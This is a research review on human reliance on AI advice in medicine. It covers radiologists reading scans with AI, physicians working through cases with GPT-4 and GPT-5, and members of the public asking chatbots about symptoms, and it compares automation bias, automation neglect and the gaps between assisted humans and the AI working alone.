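Experimenters who plant errors often make the AI wrong half the time, to get equal numbers of right and wrong answers to study. Recchia and colleagues describe a common design in research on supervising AI, in which a model argues for a wrong answer in half the cases and a person judges its argument. In one such study, by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger models and so became less accurate. If each model had instead given its own best answer, agreeing with the stronger ones would probably have made judges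 more accurate.

Trivia teams in the tournament run by Gor and colleagues faced mistakes that the AI systems made on their own. The teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%. The organisers still partly determined the AI systems' error rate, because they commissioned questions that were hard for both people and AI.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. A model tends to fail on hard or obscure questions, where the user is also likely to struggle, while an experimenter can plant a mistake in an easy case, where an attentive user would catch it. A trial with planted errors is a good way to measure how often doctors notice a dangerous recommendation. But to estimate how far doctors' overall score falls below the model's, researchers need errors that occur as often as the model's own and on the same kinds of cases.

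## Radiologists reading images with AI

Two experiments with professional radiologists found opposite errors in how they used AI advice. With chest X-rays, radiologists gave an accurate AI's predictions too little weight. With mammograms, radiologists at every level of experience followed wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The chest X-ray AI made its own mistakes, whereas researchers planted the mistakes in the mammogram experiment. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this difference may not explain the opposite results.

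### Chest X-rays with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and make diagnoses for cases from a pool of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system that uses only the image to give a probability for each of several conditions.

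The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each medical condition, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI, usually at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the AI's predictions changed a radiologist's opinion of the same scan.

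Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI's predictions agreed more closely with the specialists' judgments than those of 78% of the radiologists did, as measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a condition gets a higher predicted probability of that condition than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' would have scored 0.88.

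Seeing the AI's predictions influenced the radiologists, cutting the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. But on average it brought their probabilities no closer to the specialists' verdict, while seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4.0%.

The AI's average effect on radiologists' performance was close to zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Its predictions improved performance when they gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened it when they gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had already been confident, and usually right, that the condition was absent.

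### How an ideal reader would combine two opinions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The calculation is easiest in odds, where a probability of 10% is 1 to 9. The ideal reader multiplies the odds from their own reading by a factor that expresses how strongly the AI's prediction points towards or away from the disease.

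In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. The AI then reports 30%.

On its own, the AI's 30% is evidence for pneumonia, because only 10% of patients have it. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. If the AI and the radiologist had relied on unrelated evidence, the radiologist should multiply their own odds of 1:1 by 3.9 and end at 79%. The AI's prediction would raise the radiologist's estimate, despite being below 50%, because it would add a separate reason to suspect pneumonia.

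However, the AI's and the radiologist's estimates come from the same X-ray and probably reflect the same shadow. Suppose the radiologist would estimate a 50% chance of pneumonia for 100 of the 1,000 patients, and half of those 100 have it. The AI predicts 30% for 16 of the 50 with pneumonia and 24 of the 50 without it. Of these 40 patients, 16 (40%) have pneumonia. A prediction of 30% is low for a patient with a visible shadow, so an ideal reader would lower the estimate from 50% to 40%.

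Real readers can go wrong in the weight they give the AI and in how they treat the shared evidence. Agarwal and colleagues put both into one equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(factor from the AI's prediction) + d × log(reader's own odds)

An ideal reader gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1), and uses a factor that allows for the evidence the two share. A reader whose b is smaller than d shows *automation neglect*, giving the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion, while one whose b is larger than d shows *automation bias*. The radiologists' estimated b was 0.26 and their estimated d was 0.88, so they used about a quarter of the strength of the AI's evidence and most of their own.

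*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as independent, like someone who hears a rumour from two friends and counts it twice, although both read it in the same newspaper. Agarwal and colleagues use the broader term "signal dependence neglect". Its effect on the example depends on how much weight the radiologist gives the AI:

| How the radiologist uses the AI's 30% | Final probability of pneumonia |
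|---|---|
| Full weight, allowing for the shared X-ray (ideal) | 40% |
| About a quarter of the weight (b = 0.26), allowing for the shared X-ray | 47% |
| Full weight, as if the evidence were independent | 79% |
| About a quarter of the weight (b = 0.26), as if the evidence were independent | 59% |

Automation neglect alone leaves the radiologist at 47%, which is closer to the ideal than their initial 50%. Correlation neglect moves their estimate in the wrong direction. The real radiologists behaved like the one in the last row. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average after seeing it, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered theirs. Of the models the researchers fitted, the one with both errors matched the data best.

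In this example, automation neglect reduces the error caused by counting the shadow twice. A radiologist who learned to trust the AI fully, but still counted the shadow twice, would move from 59% to 79%. Encouraging radiologists to give the AI more weight would therefore improve their readings of some scans and worsen their readings of others.

These estimates are averages. Radiologists varied widely, and 48% of them improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for traits that predict who gains, using the same 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more, perhaps because they knew when they needed help. The extra gain was small, about half a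 percentage point for a typical difference in how well confidence matched accuracy. This is a correlation, so training radiologists to judge their own accuracy better might not have the same effect.

### Giving each case to one reader

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction: the AI, a radiologist without AI, or a radiologist with it. They weighed the harm from mistakes against the radiologist's time, which they valued at about $10 a patient. In their example of cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs a great deal more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

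Having radiologists read images with AI is rarely the best choice, because either the AI or the radiologist usually does better alone. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its predictions improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was undecided, radiologists did better without it. Readings with AI also took about 4% longer. If radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement as an ideal reader would, it would be best to show them the predictions far more often.

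The plan depends on how these radiologists used this AI. They had seen 50 example cases with its output and information about its accuracy, but did not have months of experience using it. The analysis also covers one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist has to look at the whole scan. Agarwal and colleagues say the conclusion may not apply to generative AI.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

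*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard system for classifying breast images, and the category helps doctors decide what to do next. For every mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. These suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

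The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages, assuming they describe those 40 mammograms. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

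Wrong suggestions misled many of the radiologists, and inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 difficult cases the radiologists would have got right without one. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes than this one and that no patient's care depended on the readings, so the drops don't measure the harm in routine screening.

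The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, which is why the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups scored below the 70% they would have reached by accepting everything. If the suggestions had been right for 38 of the 40 mammograms and the radiologists had accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates, the very experienced group would have scored about 80%, against 95% for the suggestions alone. Even in an experiment known for automation bias, under-reliance accounts for the gap between assisted readers and the "AI". When they rejected a correct suggestion, the radiologists may sometimes have chosen a neighbouring category, which could matter little to the patient.

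### How both results can hold

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all cases, whereas the large drops on the mammograms come from comparing cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. A radiologist who gives an AI too little weight overall can still accept a wrong suggestion, particularly on a scan they find hard.

The form of the advice also differed. A radiologist can move a slider partway towards an AI's probability, but has to accept or reject a category. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found signs that a firm label has an effect of its own. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists were asked to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and added a red triangle if the score was at least 60%.

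Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings with scores of 55% to 59% and 48% of those with scores of 60% to 65%. The AI was only slightly more confident about the second group, so the triangle probably caused most of the increase. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output as a safeguard. The chest X-ray radiologists saw probabilities and still combined them badly with their own opinions, though in a different way.

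Experience with the AI before the main test may have mattered too. The mammogram readers first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to trust the system, and they had no warning that it was about to get much worse. The chest X-ray radiologists saw examples of a real AI's output along with its track record.

A real AI tends to make more mistakes when its probability is near the middle, so a reader who sees that number can be careful. Planted errors also remove this warning, because a wrong BI-RADS category looks the same as a right one.

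The readers' initial confidence is harder to compare, because only the chest X-ray experiment recorded their opinions without AI. In that experiment, advice helped unsure radiologists, who risked little by changing their answers. Many readers may be unsure when choosing an exact category on a mammogram, which would leave them little basis for rejecting wrong advice. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so how much each contributes to the contrast is unknown.

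### Committing to an answer first

When radiologists see the AI's output can also lead them to either error, because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion or number one sees. Fogliato and colleagues tested for this by showing 11 of their radiologists the AI's output together with the X-ray, while the other 8 had to give a diagnosis before seeing the output.

Radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output could change it afterwards, but did so in only about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the group that saw the AI's output from the start. Most of the difference was in findings that weren't urgent.

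Seeing the AI's answer before diagnosing made radiologists more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts seldom disagree, those who saw it first were more accurate than those who diagnosed first when the AI was right (96% versus 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% versus 66%). Overall, the two groups scored 91% and 90%, and the AI alone scored 94%. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist could score highly by reporting very few.

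*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same reluctance to change an answer among radiologists diagnosing prostate cancer. Eight radiologists looked at MRI scans from 75 patients, decided whether each had clinically significant cancer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The researchers checked the answers against biopsies, which are a firmer standard than expert opinion. The radiologists scored 63.2% alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 69.3%. When a radiologist's first answer differed from the AI's, the radiologist switched only 20.4% of the time.

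At least a month later, the radiologists saw how well they had done alone and with the AI's help, and how well the AI had done by itself. They then read 100 scans, half of them new, with the AI's answer on screen from the start. They scored 69.6%, and the AI scored 76.0%. They overrode its answer in 21.6% of cases and were right in 35.3% of those. Compared with accepting every answer, they gained 7.6 points from correct overrides and lost 14.0 from wrong ones, which accounts for the full 6.4 points by which they trailed the AI.

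The new set of scans seems to have been easier for the AI, so the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds give a fairer comparison. On those, the assisted radiologists scored 65.7% in the first round and 64.7% in the second, while the AI scored 70.0%. Getting feedback and seeing the AI's answer earlier had no detectable effect on the radiologists' accuracy. But the researchers changed both at once, and with eight radiologists they could have missed a modest improvement.

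Pooling the radiologists' answers worked better. In the first round, the majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists was right in 73.3% of cases, four points above the AI. Each radiologist overrode the AI wrongly on some scans, but one or two wrong overrides on a scan don't change the majority vote. In the second round, the vote was right in 75.0% of cases but no longer beat the AI. Few hospitals could afford eight readers per scan.

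### Cancers that the AI misses

An AI can also mislead readers by marking nothing. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader detected 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. This experiment also tested the same readers without help, unlike the one with planted BI-RADS categories, so it gives stronger evidence that the AI led them to miss cancers they would otherwise have detected.

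AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time, which suggests how they came to miss them. False alarms caused less trouble in the same experiment, and readers handled them well, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Readers can examine and dismiss a spot that the AI wrongly marks, but they have no particular place to check when a mark is missing.

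False alarms from AI can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers called only 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% of the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

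The British researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes. A 2026 experiment with six readers, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, did the same, with the AI wrong 30% of the time. Neither experiment therefore shows how often AI mistakes mislead readers in practice. The British readers still caught 39% of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

Measured over-reliance also depends on who decides the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that the over-reliance rate fell from 15.6% to 7.8% when the researchers replaced a dataset's original labels with an independent radiologist's judgement and kept only the 27 clear cases out of 50. Part of the fall may come from dropping the ambiguous images, which people find harder. Agarwal and colleagues faced the same problem with their panel of specialists, but their main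 results held when they defined the right answers in other ways or kept only the cases where the panel clearly favoured one answer.

### AI in working hospitals

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used hospital records to follow 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, before and after a large American health system introduced an AI. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. The share of flags they rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second.

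The fall suggests that the weak response to AI in short experiments may not last. It could mean that the radiologists learned how accurate the AI was, or that they stopped checking it carefully, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet tell which. The right rejection rate depends on what share of the flags are false alarms. In studies of similar AI systems, the systems detected an average of 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If one in five patients had a clot, about 39% of such a system's flags would be false, and a radiologist who rejected only 12% of flags would be accepting most of the false alarms. The system in these hospitals may have been much more accurate than that.

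Some patients had a second scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of those second scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have cleared the clot in the meantime. Death rates hardly changed after the AI was introduced. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others rejected almost none.

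Breast screening offers the best evidence that assisted reading can help patients. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support didn't increase the number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a study of 463,094 women in routine screening in Germany, which found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while the share of women called back stayed about the same. None of these figures compares assisted reading with the AI alone.

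The Swedish programme also used the AI's assessment to send about 90% of the mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, which cut the reading workload by 44%. Its success therefore reflects how it divided the work as well as the advice that radiologists saw on their screens.

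## Physicians consulting chatbots

In most of the radiology experiments, the AI's output appeared on screen automatically. A physician with access to a chatbot has to decide whether to ask it, how much of the case to type in and which parts of a long reply to use. Any of these decisions, as well as misplaced trust, could explain why a physician scores below the chatbot.

The best-known example is a randomised trial from late 2023, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It gave 50 American physicians, about half of them still in training, an hour each to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use the internet and their normal reference works, and half also had GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the physician listed three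 possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

Physicians' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%, which they had not expected.

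That 92% comes from three runs of only six cases. GPT-4's estimated lead over the physicians working without it was 16 points, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

### Why the physicians fell short

The trial recorded the physicians' final answers but not their first opinions, so nobody can calculate how often they rejected a correct answer from GPT-4. Several explanations are therefore consistent with the scores.

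Physicians may have read the right answer and not believed it, which is under-reliance. They may never have received it, because they left out findings or asked about something narrower than the whole case. Or they may have entered the whole case but given GPT-4 worse instructions than the researchers, who had refined their prompt over several rounds using published advice. Goh and colleagues lean towards this last explanation and suggest training physicians to write prompts or building ready-made ones into hospital software. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, points out that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory and that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

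Some of the gap may also reflect how much people can write in the time they spend on a case. Physicians with GPT-4 spent a median of just under nine minutes reading each case, consulting the chatbot and typing their answer. The marking scheme gave points for each finding that supported or opposed a diagnosis, and a language model can list those in seconds.

The chat records allow a partial test of these explanations. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) sorted 95 of the trial's cases by how much of the case text the physician had entered. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted selected parts, some summarised it in their own words, and some typed short queries as if using a search engine. Those who pasted in the whole case didn't score detectably higher than the others, though they should have scored highest if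 missing information were the main problem.

This counts against missing information as the main cause, but doesn't rule it out. Physicians chose their own approach, and those who were stumped may have been more likely to paste in the whole case. Siden and colleagues also could not reliably classify the instructions that physicians added, so worse prompting remains a possible cause.

Their interviews with 22 physicians help explain why some entered so little into the chatbot. Several thought that too much text would overwhelm it. Another wanted to check an existing idea and "not have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". A physician who asks only about the diagnosis they already have in mind may never see the better one the model would have suggested. Points lost this way count as elicitation loss, even though they result from the physician's confidence in their own view.

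In a later study, physicians with a chatbot scored 21.3 points below the model alone and asked it only 30% of the case questions. On the other 70%, they had no direct answer from it to accept or reject. Physicians lose no points by not asking when they already know the answer, so the 30% figure alone doesn't show how many points they lost that way. It does show that a large gap can arise even when physicians disbelieve little of what the model tells them.

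### Decisions about tests and treatment

Goh also led a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested management reasoning, which means choosing tests and treatments while weighing risks and the patient's wishes. Such decisions often have no single right answer. The 92 physicians worked on five cases and received new information in stages, as they would in a hospital. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%.

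The trial can't rule out a moderate gap between the assisted physicians and GPT-4, since the confidence interval for the physicians' score relative to GPT-4's runs from 9 points below to 7 points above. Physicians who ignored GPT-4 also missed out on fewer points than in the diagnostic trial, because it scored 8 points above physicians working without it, compared with 18 points between the medians there.

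Graders gave credit for good suggestions and took nothing off for bad ones, so over-reliance on GPT-4's wrong ideas would hardly show up in the scores. In a separate rating, the share of answers with potential for severe harm was nearly the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%). Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length cut the benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from writing more.

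### Advice with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues looked for over-reliance directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published in *NEJM AI*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to assess their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

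| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the drop on them was about twice as large, at 28 points for the reasoning score and 37 for the top diagnosis. Participants could also choose whether to look at the recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group did, and the effect on them was presumably even larger.

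On the same assumption, however, the physicians still ranked the right diagnosis first in more than half of the cases with a planted error. If each error made the recommended diagnosis wrong, the recommendations were right in at most three cases out of six, and the physicians did much better than the advice they were given. So the trial shows how much harm wrong advice can do, but its physicians did not perform worse than their "model". The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training made physicians more careful.

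The drop may reflect the effect of bad advice from any source rather than automation bias, since wrong information from a colleague can also mislead physicians. Greater scepticism towards every answer is not an obvious remedy, because physicians would also reject more correct answers.

To test whether the source of the advice matters, researchers could give another group of physicians the same flawed recommendations labelled as a colleague's opinion. If this group lost as many points as the physicians who saw GPT-4o's name, automation bias would not be needed to explain the loss. A smaller loss would suggest that physicians defer more to a machine. The researchers would also need a group that received the error-free recommendations under the colleague's label, because physicians might pay less attention to a colleague whether the advice was right or wrong.

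The 14-point difference is also ambiguous because it compares wrong advice with right advice. Physicians who saw an error also missed the help a correct recommendation would have given them, so some of the difference may be lost benefit and the rest harm from being misled. Separating the two requires a group that receives no recommendations.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial in which 13 family physicians from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose voices and answers GPT-4o generated. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and, in about half of them, displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. In the others it ran without showing the physician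 anything, so the researchers could check how often physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched one that the assistant rated as highly likely. The bottom row comes from the study, and the top row can be calculated from the study's other counts.

| | Assistant hidden | Assistant visible |
|---|---|---|
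| Assistant right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Physicians who saw the AI's wrong suggestion made the same mistake 57% of the time, but those who had never seen it still did so 40% of the time, probably because some cases mislead both people and AI. The 57% alone would therefore exaggerate how much physicians over-relied on the AI. On these figures, seeing the suggestions explains perhaps eight of the 29 shared mistakes, and even that number is uncertain because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

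Displaying the suggestions increased agreement by about as much when they were wrong (16 points) as when they were right (18 points). The physicians still benefited, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. After adjustment, their three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant visible and 62.3% with it hidden. The assistant helped most in the hardest cases, but in the easiest quarter the physicians did slightly better without it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory, because they rated the cases' difficulty by the unassisted physicians' results.

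The assisted physicians did about as well as the assistant alone, but the estimate is imprecise. Even when scored alone, the assistant had only the patient's replies to the physician. If the physician never asked about a rash, the assistant had no information about it either, so poor questioning lowered both scores. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 worked from the complete case. A model with all the facts is harder to match than one that shares the physician's gaps in information.

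The study appeared in September 2026, but the consultations took place in spring 2025, and the assistant used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys, the company that makes the assistant.

### Trials with GPT-5 and later models

Even with stronger models, physicians assisted by AI still score below the AI alone. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 physicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, could give up to three diagnoses for each difficult kidney case. Those without AI included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time. Those with AI answered on their own first, then could revise after seeing a suggestion from GPT-5. Their final answers included the correct diagnosis 57.5% of the time, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

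Every physician in the AI group saw the same prepared suggestions, so none could lose points by failing to ask or by writing a poor prompt. That leaves misjudgement of the AI's answers, an explanation that the 2024 trial could not isolate. In 178 cases the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but the physician corrected the answer in only 85 of them, an adoption rate of 47.8%. The rate was 64.3% among the dermatology physicians whom Chanda and colleagues studied. The other 93 cases make up about a third of all the answers in the AI group, more than enough to account for a gap of 20 points.

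Physicians could also add GPT-5's suggestion without giving up their favourite diagnosis, because the list had three places. Those who left off a right suggestion must have thought it implausible, overlooked it or decided not to revise. Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after the physician saw a wrong suggestion. Over-reliance clearly did little damage, but because the 69 include cases where GPT-5 was also right, the figure doesn't show how often physicians resisted wrong suggestions.

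These results differ greatly from those with planted errors in Pakistan, and the study designs suggest several reasons. The kidney specialists had committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which tends to make people stick to it. GPT-5's errors were not planted, and there were fewer of them than in the Pakistani study.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with a trial from April 2026, tested physicians on a task closer to their ordinary work. The 100 cases came from messages general physicians had sent to specialists for advice, with details changed to protect the patients. Each of 101 American physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and a plan scored well if it included the important actions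 and avoided the harmful ones. The physicians had nearly the same written instructions as the models, so the researchers' prompt gave the models less of an advantage than in 2024.

Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored lower than plans leading models produced alone. Part of this gap came from physicians not using GPT-5.4. Only 72 of the 101 physicians appear in the chat records, and they sent an average of 1.8 messages in the cases where they consulted it. Sending more messages did not predict a better plan.

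More of the model's advice was lost after it reached the physicians, as the transcripts contain many appropriate recommendations that they left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if each physician had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended in their conversation, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's answers in the conversations. The physicians had therefore thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 missed, and they could have outscored it without judging which of its recommendations to believe.

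Physicians may leave out a recommendation for reasons other than distrust. A physician who agrees with all ten items on a list may write down only the six that seem worth mentioning. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy physician may not think of as part of a reply, even when the instructions ask for them. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it.

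### Whether the gap has narrowed

The trials that report comparable percentages for all three conditions give no sign that the gap is closing as models improve.

| Trial | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone | Gap to model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 16 points |
| Management-reasoning trial | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 1 point |
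| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 20 points |

Physicians making diagnoses with GPT-4 gained 2 points, although the model led them by 18. With GPT-5, they gained 20 points, half of the model's 40-point lead. The newer model may be more convincing as well as more accurate, and physicians may have become used to chatbots.

The study designs could also explain much of the improvement. In the kidney trial, physicians without AI had no other sources to consult, which left more room for GPT-5 to improve on their results, while those in the 2024 trial had the internet and their reference works. GPT-5's suggestions also appeared automatically. Bentegeac and colleagues give both as likely reasons for their positive result, and cite trials in which training or a more structured way of working with the AI clearly improved results. All of these trials used written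 or simulated cases, in which someone had already gathered the relevant facts or prepared a patient to supply them. With a real patient, a physician must first work out which facts the chatbot needs and gather them.

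## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms usually have no medical training to help them decide which facts to mention or which parts of the reply to believe. In the Oxford trial described at the start, participants named a relevant condition far less often than the chatbots did alone. Bean and colleagues kept the conversations, so they could check whether the chatbot had failed to mention a relevant condition or the participant had left it out of their answer.

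### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of medical problems people meet in everyday life, and revised them until all three agreed on what the patient should do. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a severe headache, caused by bleeding around the brain. Others involve gallstones, pneumonia or a common cold. Each description included details that didn't matter, such as the student's degree course, so participants had to work out what was important. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists.

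The 1,298 British participants each played the patient in up to two of these scenarios. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used their usual sources, most often the National Health Service website. Each group provided 600 answers.

Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions they thought relevant to that choice. The level of care counted as correct if it matched the doctors' verdict, and the conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

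In the control group, 47% of answers named a relevant condition, compared with about a third in the chatbot groups, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that a doctor would want to rule out first.

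The results for choosing care were less dramatic. The models alone were correct 56.3% of the time, and people using them were correct less than 44.2% of the time, which was not detectably different from the control group. On their project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. That is true for naming conditions, but the trial found no such advantage for choosing care, which matters more to a patient deciding whether to go to hospital.

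Participants who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions. These participants never learned how well they had done.

### Where the right answer was lost

A user can miss the right answer because the chatbot never mentions it (a failure of elicitation), or because the chatbot mentions it but the user leaves it out of their final answer (a failure of selection).

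The table follows the relevant conditions from the model's own answers to the users' answers. The losses are calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
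| User's final answer contained one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Lost in elicitation | 29 points | 32 points | 18 points | 26 points |
| Lost in selection | over 31 points | over 32 points | over 38 points | over 34 points |

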